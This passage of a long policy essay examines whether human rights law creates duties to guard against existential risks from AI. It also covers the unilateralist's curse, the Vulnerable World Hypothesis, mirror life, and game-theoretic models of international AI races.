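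The committee is stricter about weapons. In its view, states should not develop autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgment unless their use has been shown to comply with Article 6. This is close to the strong form of precaution. The committee also says that states must stop developing nuclear weapons and destroy their stockpiles. The United States, Russia, Britain and France are all parties to the Covenant and still have nuclear weapons, which suggests that a general comment can achieve little when powerful states disagree with it.

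The right to life also covers fewer harms than the term "existential risk". It would apply if an AI killed everyone alive, but it would not obviously apply to a permanent dictatorship that left its subjects alive, or to the loss of generations who would otherwise have been born.

### The European test of a real and immediate risk

The European Court of Human Rights has used a more demanding phrase than "reasonably foreseeable". In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection for particular people, the court asked whether the authorities "knew or ought to have known" of a "real and immediate risk" to those people's lives. Someone threatened by a known attacker can meet this test much more easily than someone who fears a technology that does not exist yet.

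The European Court of Human Rights applied the test to a dangerous industry in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). In April 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in a suburb of Istanbul, causing a landslide that buried slum housing and killed 39 people, including nine members of the applicant's family. The court's *Guide on case-law of the Convention*, updated in September 2025, explains why Turkey was responsible. The authorities knew or should have known about the danger, and the city had opposed a recommendation that would have required a system for releasing the gas safely. Such a system would not have taken an excessive share of the state's resources. The court also criticised the rules for opening, running and supervising the tip.

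Two duties follow from this case. A state must protect people from an immediate danger that it knows about, and it must have adequate rules for the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues use the second duty as their model for AI. It suits AI better because a government can license an industry without knowing who its victims would be.

A claimant would still have to show a serious risk to life. The guide describes a "real" risk as a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat, and says "imminence" involves closeness in place and time. The court's 2025 judgment in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* shows that these requirements can be flexible. The case concerned waste that was illegally dumped, buried and burned in Campania over many years. Residents did not have to prove that a particular pollutant had caused a particular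 illness, because they had lived for a long time in municipalities that the authorities had identified as affected.

A European court would probably find the threat of human extinction from AI neither sufficiently ascertainable nor close enough in time, unless the evidence became much stronger. An applicant could argue that, as in Campania, she should not have to prove exactly how the harm would reach her, but the waste in Campania was already in the ground. So far as anyone knows, nobody has built an AI system that could cause human extinction, and experts disagree about when, or whether, anyone will.

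The European Court of Human Rights judges a state by the information available to it at the time. In 1998 it rejected a claim from a woman with leukaemia whose father had been present at British nuclear tests, because the evidence did not show that the authorities knew enough to be expected to warn her parents. Governments would find it harder to plead ignorance about AI, because researchers have issued warnings publicly and some have warned ministers directly.

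### Whether the United States is already in breach

The United States, home to many of the leading AI developers, ratified the Covenant in June 1992. Since 2023, advocates of regulation have argued that it may be in breach of Article 6, which in the committee's view requires a state to protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats from companies in its territory. They say the American government foresaw the threat from AI, because a White House research strategy published in 2023 listed existential risk from artificial general intelligence among its long-term concerns. (Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual work.) They say the government also knew that companies such as OpenAI were trying to build it. They conclude that the United States failed to take adequate preventive measures, because it had not introduced licensing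 and supervision, which the European judgments show were available.

The White House document shows that officials had heard of the danger. It is weaker evidence that they considered the danger likely enough to be reasonably foreseeable, since a research strategy may list a risk because nobody understands it yet. The United States could also point to measures it has taken. Druzin and colleagues describe President Biden's order of October 2023, which aimed to set standards for AI developers but did not address extinction. The Trump administration revoked it. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from AI in 2024, but the state passed a narrower law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The committee lets a state choose among appropriate measures, so a complainant would have to show that the American measures were inadequate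 as a whole, not merely that they lacked a licensing system.

The United States also rejects some of the UN Human Rights Committee's premises. The Covenant requires a state to protect people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction". The United States has long held that a person must meet both conditions, so it would owe nothing under the Covenant to someone in Kenya. The committee treats either condition as sufficient. It also extends jurisdiction to people abroad if a state's activities affect their right to life "in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". According to Northeastern University School of Law's *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (2018), the usual test is whether the state controls the person, while the committee's test is whether the state controls the person's enjoyment of the right. In October 2017 the United States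 objected to this part of the committee's draft and to its account of states' duties concerning private companies.

International courts are divided on duties to people abroad. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that a state can be responsible for significant harm to people outside its territory if the harm originates within that territory. The European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), in which six young Portuguese people complained about the emissions of Portugal and 32 other states. The court accepted that climate change is "of a truly existential nature for humankind", but held that the 32 foreign governments did not have jurisdiction over the applicants. It left open how it would decide a more local cross-border case.

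This dispute matters less when the threat is extinction, because an AI system that killed everyone would kill more than 300 million people inside the United States, whom the Covenant protects even on the American reading. The objection about private companies is more damaging because it applies even to deaths inside the United States.

The committee's wording limits the duty, which answers another objection, that a state required to protect everyone on Earth from foreseeable threats would have to prevent every death it could. The duty to people abroad covers only activities that take place at least partly in the state's territory or under its jurisdiction and that directly affect life, and it requires only reasonable measures. A duty covering AI training in California would not require the United States to prevent deaths from malaria in Malawi, because the training does not cause them.

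These limits are less clear where other people's choices contribute to the harm. Suppose an American company publishes an AI model, and a group in another country removes its safeguards and uses it to design a virus. The committee has not said whether the company's effect on the victims would be direct. A body hearing such a claim would also need a way to dismiss imaginary threats, such as requiring a coherent account of how the harm would occur, as the German court did.

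### Whether precaution would block useful technology

Some critics would reject the duty even if the law could support it. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted by Druzin and colleagues, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk at present. He argues that the benefits of AI are certain and substantial, while experts do not agree that the danger exists, so regulation should wait until regulators know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, writing in 2019 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, warn that precaution would limit innovation and discourage people from using AI. They say exaggerated fears lead to unnecessary barriers when existing laws or more nuanced rules could address the problems.

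Druzin and colleagues reply that by the time there is proof, it may be too late. They also point out that the Rio Declaration asks for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to reach a goal, and does not require a full cost-benefit analysis before action. Cass Sunstein, whom critics of precaution often cite, supports a form of precaution in his Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

The reply only partly succeeds. The burden of prevention still matters under the right to life, because the committee does not expect a state to accept a disproportionate one. Sunstein makes an exception where caution would itself cause extremely significant losses, and the critics say roughly this about AI. Those losses could include lives. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which Druzin and colleagues cite, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life, for example during outbreaks of disease.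 If a ban delayed a treatment, patients might be able to invoke the same right.

If AI systems cause small accidents before they can cause large ones, regulators will learn from waiting, as McGinnis proposes. But if the first serious loss of control cannot be reversed, they will learn too late. Nobody knows which is more likely, but in the meantime a government can require companies to test their systems and report dangerous results. Such a rule would block very little innovation and would give regulators the knowledge McGinnis wants them to have. Castro and McLaughlin's objection to exaggerated barriers is also much weaker against it. The right to life therefore supports a duty to investigate and supervise AI much better than a duty to stop it.

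### Who could hear a claim

Druzin and colleagues suggest that campaigners could take AI to human rights bodies, as climate campaigners have done. Several bodies might hear a claim:

| Body | Who could complain | What it could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Human Rights Committee, individual complaints | A victim, if the accused state has accepted the procedure | Find a violation and recommend a remedy | The United States has not accepted it |
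| UN Human Rights Committee, complaints between states | A state, if both sides have accepted the procedure | Help the two sides settle, and issue a report | States appear never to have used it |
| European Court of Human Rights | A victim within the accused state's jurisdiction | Give a binding judgment and award compensation | The United States and China are not members |
| Inter-American Commission on Human Rights | Individuals and groups, including against the United States | Recommend measures | The United States does not regard its recommendations as binding |

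The United States has accepted the procedure for complaints between states, so another government could test the argument about Article 6 if it were willing to strain diplomatic relations. Americans would have difficulty making it in their own courts, because the Senate declared on ratification that the Covenant's main provisions were not directly enforceable there. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, so neither of the committee's procedures applies, and an argument against China would have to rely on customary law.

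A claim at the European Court of Human Rights could produce a binding judgment, for instance against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters. The applicant would have to show that she was personally a victim, since the court does not hear complaints on behalf of the general public. If she won, the government would usually have some choice about how to comply, so the court would be unlikely to order the closure of a laboratory. The court can also order temporary measures to prevent irreparable harm, which would be more useful than compensation in a case about extinction. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider asked for such an order in August 2008, and the court refused.

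As of October 2026, nobody appears to have filed a claim with any of these bodies alleging that a state violated the right to life by failing to guard against extinction from AI.

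## How dangerous technologies spread beyond one state's control

A court hearing a claim about AI and the right to life would have to ask what the accused government could have done, which depends on the government and on how far the technology has spread. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two rabbits shipped from England to Australia so he could hunt them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this as an example of one person deciding for everybody. A customs officer could have refused the shipment, but no Australian government has since managed to eradicate the rabbits.

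### Who can still stop it

A dangerous technology can pass through four stages: invention, when somebody works out how to make it; production; release, through use, publication, theft or accident; and effects. The table shows who can still stop four technologies at each stage. Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying sulphate particles high in the atmosphere.

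| Technology | Invention | Production | Release | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nobody now, because the principles are public | States that control the nuclear material | The state that holds the weapon, until launch | Nobody can call back the fallout |
| Engineered organisms | Funders, laboratories and journals | The laboratory, its government and its suppliers of synthetic DNA | The laboratory, if its containment holds | Health services early in an outbreak, later perhaps nobody |
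| Solar geoengineering | Nobody now, because the basic method is public | States with suitable aircraft | The state that sprays, or others through pressure on it | The state that sprays, by stopping |
| Advanced AI | The leading developers and their governments, for the newest methods | States that host the chip factories, data centres and developers | The developer and its government | The developer, if the system runs only on its own computers; nobody, once others have copies |

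States lose control of different technologies at different stages. A state can build a nuclear weapon and keep it in a bunker for decades. An engineered organism can escape by accident and then copy itself. Solar geoengineering is the easiest of the four technologies to reverse, because sulphate particles fall out of the upper atmosphere within a year or two after spraying stops. Temperatures would then rise quickly, however, if the particles had been offsetting a lot of warming.

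A company that runs an AI system on its own computers and sells access can later withdraw the system. It permanently loses that ability if it publishes the weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the system.

### How risk grows with the number of actors

Control also weakens as more people become able to produce or release a technology. Suppose that n actors each have an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is

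1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose that every actor with access to a technology is equally careful, and that each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. The yearly risk of at least one catastrophe is then about 0.5% with five actors and about 39% with 500. Over ten years, the risk is about 5% with five actors and more than 99% with 500.

The formula shows that a government can achieve more on its own when fewer actors are able to cause the disaster. If 100 of the 500 actors were in one country and it made them all perfectly safe, the yearly risk would fall only from 39% to 33%. A country with four of the five actors could cut the risk from 0.5% to 0.1% in the same way.

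The numbers are invented, and real actors are neither identical nor independent. If one of the five had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would rise from 0.5% to about 5.4%, nearly all of it due to that one actor. Averages can therefore mislead when the group is small. Dependence between actors can lower the total risk. If all 500 laboratories relied on the same safety equipment, and only a fault that struck them all at once could cause a disaster, the yearly risk would still be 0.1%.

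### When the most optimistic actor decides

The formula applies even if every actor wants what is best for the world. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that the twenty most technologically advanced nations could each cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Nineteen study the idea and decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead, cooling the whole planet.

The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone. The member with the most optimistic estimate in effect decides for the group, and the highest of many estimates is probably too high. Suppose a project would do harm, and each actor's estimate of its value contains a random error, typically about as large as the harm. A single actor then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the harm for a benefit. The chance that at least one actor makes this mistake rises to about 50% with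 four actors and about 97% with twenty, the number in the aerosol example.

Nuclear secrets have also spread beyond state control. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided not to reveal it. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

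Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, accept a majority vote, or judge the project's value as if everyone else who had assessed it was right to be more pessimistic. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until a conference could agree on guidelines the following year.

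National law does not fully solve the problem, because even if every scientist obeys her own country's law, the most permissive country decides for the rest. Treaties can face the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. Where an agreement needs every party's consent, the government most pessimistic about it can block it, as any permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution.

One objection to the principle that Bostrom and colleagues propose is that dissidents and mavericks have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case and admit that their principle might not have improved history overall. They answer that people may remember the successes better than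 the failures, and that scholars in the past were perhaps too deferential for other reasons. The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses their admission to argue against them.

The objection is much weaker when a release can't be undone. A group that wrongly decides to wait can change its mind later, but nobody can recall a self-copying organism that one member has wrongly released. The case for conformity is therefore stronger for pathogens than for leaked documents.

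### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, and offers a theory of why governments might fail to cope with a black ball, a technology that could destroy civilization. It begins with Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and asks what would have happened if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have closed every physics department, but some displaced physicists would have guessed the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the secret independently. Bostrom thinks cities would then have been destroyed one after another.

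The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world like the present one, in which:

1. states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking even the laws that almost everyone supports;
2. there is no reliable way to make states co-operate when their vital security interests are at stake;
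3. people and governments have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is well short of extinction, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology ever threatened humanity's survival.

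Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable, each named after an imaginary case:

- In "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so simple that a handful of malicious people are enough to bring it about.
- In "safe first strike", a few powerful states can cause devastation and have strong incentives to do it, for instance because whoever attacks first survives.
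- In "worse global warming", millions of people each gain from doing slight damage, and the damage adds up to a catastrophe.
- In "surprising strangelets", a technology carries a hidden danger, such as a physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet. Even well-coordinated governments would go ahead, because they would think it safe.

He considers four remedies. Halting all technological development would be unrealistic and itself catastrophic, although governments can sensibly slow particular dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones. Changing people's motives would help little against "easy nukes", because one determined person might be enough to cause a disaster. That leaves extremely effective preventive policing within states, and global governance strong enough to make states co-operate.

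To show what the policing might involve, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer when somebody seems to be preparing an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Such policing could stop a lone bomber, but stopping a government that wanted to strike first would take global governance. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk.

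Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he does not say that governments should build this system. He says that the case for surveillance and global governance is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. But he worries about waiting, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

### Objections to the premises and the remedy

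Nobody knows whether future technologies will include capabilities that could devastate civilization. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, even if policing and governance stay as they are. Nielsen says that he implicitly believed this for most of his life but now has doubts. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and might learn enough chemistry to light one before they understood that it would spread across the planet. The example shows that a world can be vulnerable without its inhabitants suspecting it, but it gives no reason to think that the Earth is like that.

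In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that invention resembles a random draw. Each technology depends on earlier ones, so he thinks experts could map the possible paths and identify dangerous branches in advance. He offers this as an addition to Bostrom's programme. Experts have a mixed record of such foresight. On the day Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, he had read a report in which Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the age, dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". But biologists have since identified at least one possible black ball, mirror life, well before anyone could make it.

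Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so a surveillance state might produce the people it was watching for. Bostrom expects that halving their number would cut the risk from "easy nukes" technologies by only 5 or 10%, since for some of these technologies one such person would be enough. But that argument is about shrinking the group, so it does not address the worry that the surveillance he proposes might enlarge it.

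The strongest objections concern who would hold the power. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn of "pervasive planetary surveillance" and of a global security elite that pursues the interests of powerful states while claiming to act for humanity. Bostrom concedes much of this. He writes that political progress might end for good if a bad ideology captured a world government. On the wider definition of existential risk, that would be an existential catastrophe. Surveillance on this scale would therefore replace one existential risk with another, and nobody knows either probability well enough to say that this would be worthwhile. It is easier to defend measures aimed at the specific materials, machines or skills that a dangerous technology needs.

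### Points of control

Nuclear weapons show how well controlling materials can limit a technology's spread. Making a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are scarce. Nielsen quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American weapons designer, who thought a crude bomb would be alarmingly simple to build for someone who already had the plutonium. Governments have kept control of the material long after losing control of the knowledge. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and no private group is believed ever to have had one. Cheaper ways of enriching uranium could weaken this barrier. Bostrom would discourage research into them, because he thinks slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not be worth the risk.

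Synthetic DNA is harder to control than plutonium. Many researchers order it from specialist companies, and many large suppliers voluntarily check orders against a list of dangerous sequences before filling them. But a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't check, and some laboratories own machines that make DNA. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored providers should make DNA as a service, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. DNA is also cheap and has countless harmless uses, unlike plutonium, so a government cannot treat every buyer as a suspect.

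AI depends on advanced chips, and few companies can make them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading AI chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a town. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the limits several times.

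Export limits can slow a rival without stopping it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the American limits. Controlling chips also restricts training more than use, because running a finished model takes far fewer of them. A government that monitors every large data centre might know who is building the most powerful systems and still miss a small group that is misusing a published model.

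### AI before and after release

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, reported in January 2026 that a handful of companies in the United States had built every frontier AI model since 2023. On this evidence, AI looks about as controllable as nuclear weapons were in 1946, when only one country had them.

But in the same analysis, Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by only seven months on average, with gaps of between four and fourteen months. In October 2025 Epoch had estimated that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were about three months behind the best models of any kind. These figures are averages over general tests, so the lag for a particular dangerous skill could be much longer or shorter.

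Suppose an American company finished training a system in January that could help an amateur start a pandemic, and the United States government forbade its release. The government could enforce the ban, because the company and its computers would be within reach of American courts. But if other developers were three to seven months behind, one of them might publish a system with the same ability between April and August. The ban would then delay the spread of the capability by only a few months, which the government could use to prepare vaccines or persuade other governments to forbid publication too. Those governments might not agree, because each would fear falling behind.

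Whether a state can control AI therefore depends on which state it is and whether the model has been released. Before release, the United States and China can each control their own developers, and together they could probably hold back nearly all of the most capable systems. Uruguay lacks this control because it has no developers of such systems to regulate. Once someone has published a model's weights, no state can control it, because no government can collect the copies.

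A leading state that says no state can control a technology may be describing the result of its own decision not to act earlier. This excuse is stronger if another country released the technology first.

### Mirror life

Mirror life would be made of molecules that are mirror images of those in every known organism. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars instead.

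Such a bacterium might be very hard to stop. Immune systems often recognise microbes by the shape of their molecules and might fail to recognise this one, so it could cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect it, so it could also spread more easily through the environment.

For some years scientists regarded mirror life as an attractive goal. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, for work on mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The biologists Kate Adamala and John Glass started work on a mirror cell at about that time. In December 2024 both joined more than 30 other scientists from ten countries in a warning in the journal *Science*, published with a technical report of about 300 pages. The signatories included two Nobel laureates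 and several of the people who had led the effort to create mirror life, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. They wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms without "compelling evidence for reassurance". In *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, Adamala and Glass describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who do not often call for a ban.

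The danger is uncertain. Asimov Press counted hundreds of uses of "may" and "possible" in the technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. Its reversed structure might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to British government advisers cited in kz24.news' Russian-language report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. Nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the organism. Still, the warning gives a coherent causal account, offers published evidence, and comes from people who had professional reasons to want the research to continue, none of which was true of the complaint about the Large Hadron Collider.

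The signatories estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away and would need large investments, so funders had considerable power over the project. Several American funders have confirmed they will not pay for attempts to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The signatories believed that no researchers were still trying to make mirror bacteria. Scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the US National Academies, whose workshop also considered how to govern the steps towards a mirror bacterium. Most critics would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because these cannot reproduce and may lead to longer-lasting drugs.

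Governments moved more slowly. In July 2026 the White House released a policy on high-risk biology. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) explains that the policy prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that makes organisms more harmful. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) adds that the policy is based on the possible consequences of research, whereas earlier rules relied on a list of known pathogens. This could help with mirror life, which has not been created and so is on no such list. A Ukrainian news report, РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*, says that the policy mentions "mirror organisms". But a ban on federal money does not stop a privately funded laboratory or one in another country. The UN Secretary-General's scientific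 advisers also issued a warning in 2026, according to kz24.news. As of October 2026, no government appears to have made it a crime to create mirror life.

Three days after the White House released its policy, the American research institute RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). It argues that governments must act before the first organism exists, because containment might become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. Regulators could not count on early warning signs or learn from a small accident. There might be no gap between producing mirror life and releasing it, unlike with nuclear weapons, which governments have been able to keep in storage for 80 years.

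Nidhi Kalra, Forrest Crawford and colleagues also think some scientists might make mirror life in good faith, because they reject the warnings or believe they can control the risk. This is the unilateralist's curse, and American restraint alone would not remove it. The researchers therefore want the United States to seek joint restraint, above all with China, to share its risk assessments openly, and to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects that another country is trying. The United States would give up little by making this promise if the warning is right, since a mirror bacterium that spread around the world would be useless as a weapon to anyone who wanted to survive it. A government that thought it could control the organism might still consider it a useful weapon, so Kalra, Crawford and colleagues emphasize persuading foreign scientists that the danger is real.

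## Why states that see the danger still do not hold back

A state would lose little by giving up mirror life, but other dangerous technologies could bring large rewards. The country that builds advanced AI first may gain wealth and military power, while the safety gained by holding back is shared by all countries, including those that gave up nothing. A government can therefore believe a warning and still have selfish reasons to go ahead.

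### Who pays for safety that everyone enjoys

Safety from extinction is a global public good. Countries that did not help provide it cannot be excluded from it, and protecting Norway does not reduce the protection available to Kenya.

Suppose that a measure costs $100 billion and saves lives around the world worth $1 trillion. A state with 4% of the world's people, roughly the American share, receives 4% of the lives saved, worth $40 billion. If it paid the whole cost, it would lose $60 billion on a project that repays the world ten times over. (Some measures are cheap enough to pass even this test, as the American package of pandemic defences seemed to be.)

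Splitting the cost among 25 such states helps, but each would still gain by not paying. Each would pay $4 billion and receive $40 billion in benefits. If one state kept its $4 billion while the others paid, and the benefit shrank in proportion, that state would lose only $1.6 billion in benefits and come out $2.4 billion ahead. The same is true for each of the others. Governments deal with this problem at home by taxing everyone, but there is no world government to tax 190-odd countries.

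The economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by how many countries have to act. He gives an example of each type in *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, an article for the magazine Resources. The last column of the table extends his types to dangerous technologies.

| Type | What success requires | Barrett's example | Technologies that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One capable country succeeds | Deflecting an asteroid | A vaccine against many engineered viruses; a reliable way to control advanced AI, if its inventors share it |
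| Weakest link | Every country that could spoil the result does its part | Eradicating smallpox | Never making mirror life; never releasing an AI system that nobody can recall |
| Aggregate effort | Enough countries do enough in total | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Shrinking the world's nuclear arsenals |

In *Why Cooperate?*, Barrett is sure that the world would find the money to deflect an asteroid, since a single country would gain enough to justify paying for it alone. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, is less confident, because leaders would still prefer another capable country to pay.

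Smallpox was harder to deal with. When the eradication campaign began, the disease was killing over a million people a year, almost all of them in poor countries. Rich countries also gained from eradication, because they could stop using a costly and sometimes dangerous vaccine. But success depended on health workers in Somalia, who had to isolate the last patient with endemic smallpox in 1977 and vaccinate the people around him. Somalia's government fell in 1991, and Barrett doubts that anyone could have eradicated the disease after that.

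Restraint over AI, like smallpox eradication, can be undone by a single country, at least if that country is one of the few able to build the most advanced systems. No country stood to gain by letting smallpox circulate at home, so each was willing to do its part if the others did theirs. A country that broke an agreement on AI, however, might gain something valuable. Whether it would be tempted depends on how that gain compares with the danger to itself.

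Anomaly also warns against stretching the idea of a public good to cover whatever a moral theory recommends. The idea is appealing because everyone can recognise the benefit, whatever their moral views. This is more clearly true of survival than of avoiding the "flawed" futures in Bostrom's definition.

### A race between two states

Imagine two states that could each build a powerful and dangerous AI system. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 1, which stands for what it has now. If one races alone, there is a probability q of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If it avoids catastrophe, it gains g on top of what it had. On average, the lone racer gets

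(1 − q)(1 + g)

Racing alone beats mutual restraint only if (1 − q)(1 + g) is more than 1, where q is the risk of catastrophe and g is the gain from racing alone. So g must exceed q/(1 − q). With a 10% risk of catastrophe, the gain has to be more than about 11%. A gain of 5% gives 0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back. A gain of 30% gives 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so the state will race even if it is certain that its rival won't.

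Once its rival is racing, a state can do better by racing too. Suppose the loser of the race loses 40% of what it had, because the winner can dictate terms. A state that holds back while its rival races gets 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If it joins in, the hurry might raise the risk from 10% to 15%, but it has an even chance of winning. If the winner gains 5%, the state can expect 0.85 × (1.05 + 0.6)/2, or about 0.70. That is better than 0.54, although both states are much worse off than if neither had raced.

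| This state's choice | Payoff if the rival holds back | Payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 1 | 0.54 |
| Race for a gain of 5% | 0.945 | 0.70 |
| Race for a gain of 30% | 1.17 | 0.81 |

If a state gains enough by racing while its rival holds back, it does better by racing whatever the rival does. Two states in this position face a prisoner's dilemma, since both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. If the gain is smaller, each state does best by doing what the other does. This is an assurance game, in which each state holds back if it trusts the other to do the same.

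Governments act on the risk they perceive, so a change of belief can change which of the two games they are playing. For a gain of 30%, the dividing line is a risk of about 23%. A government that puts the risk at 10% will race. If it raises its estimate to 25%, racing alone is worth 0.75 × 1.3 = 0.975, and it would rather hold back as long as its rival does. Persuading both governments that the danger is greater could make restraint stable, even if the gain stays the same.

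Persuading only one of the two governments may achieve nothing. Suppose one believes the risk is 25% and the other still believes it is 10%. The sceptical government races. The worried government's expected payoff is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 if it stays out. If it thinks joining would raise the risk to 30%, its expected payoff from racing is about 0.67, so it enters a race it considers extremely dangerous. It would stay out only if it thought joining would push the risk above about 53%.

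All these numbers are invented, and the result is sensitive to how much the loser gives up. If the loss were only 5% instead of 40%, a state that put the risk at 10% and expected a gain of 5% would get 0.855 by staying out and 0.85 by joining, so it would let its rival race alone. Fear of what the winner will do therefore matters at least as much as greed for the prize.

Suspicion that a rival will build a dangerous technology can be enough to make a state race to build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. If it goes ahead, it sees a 10% chance of losing control of the system, which would threaten human survival. If it stops, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead and either lose control or have the United States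 at its mercy. If the United States considers being at China's mercy as bad as a loss of control, it will choose the 10% risk, and China could reason the same way.

A state does not have to be certain of its rival's restraint, however. Let a be what it loses by racing when the rival holds back, and b what it loses by holding back when the rival races. It should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above

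b/(a + b)

In the example with a gain of 5%, a is 0.055 and b is about 0.16, so the state must be about 75% confident that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their argument with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, a is 8 and b is 1, so 11% confidence would be enough. They conclude that an agreement could last even if inspections were far from perfect. This is right if racing alone is nearly as disastrous as they think, but a government that saw racing alone as only slightly worse than mutual restraint would need to trust its rival a great deal.

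### How a race affects safety

States in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

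Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity between the teams. If e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, and there are n teams, they settle on

s = μ/(en)

or on total safety if this comes to 1 or more. The reason is that a team which trims its precautions wins slightly more often, but it also adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. With many competitors, it would seldom have won anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity makes the extra wins more valuable. A high μ makes them rarer, because skill then counts for more than recklessness.

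Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. If μ is 1.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | No team knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
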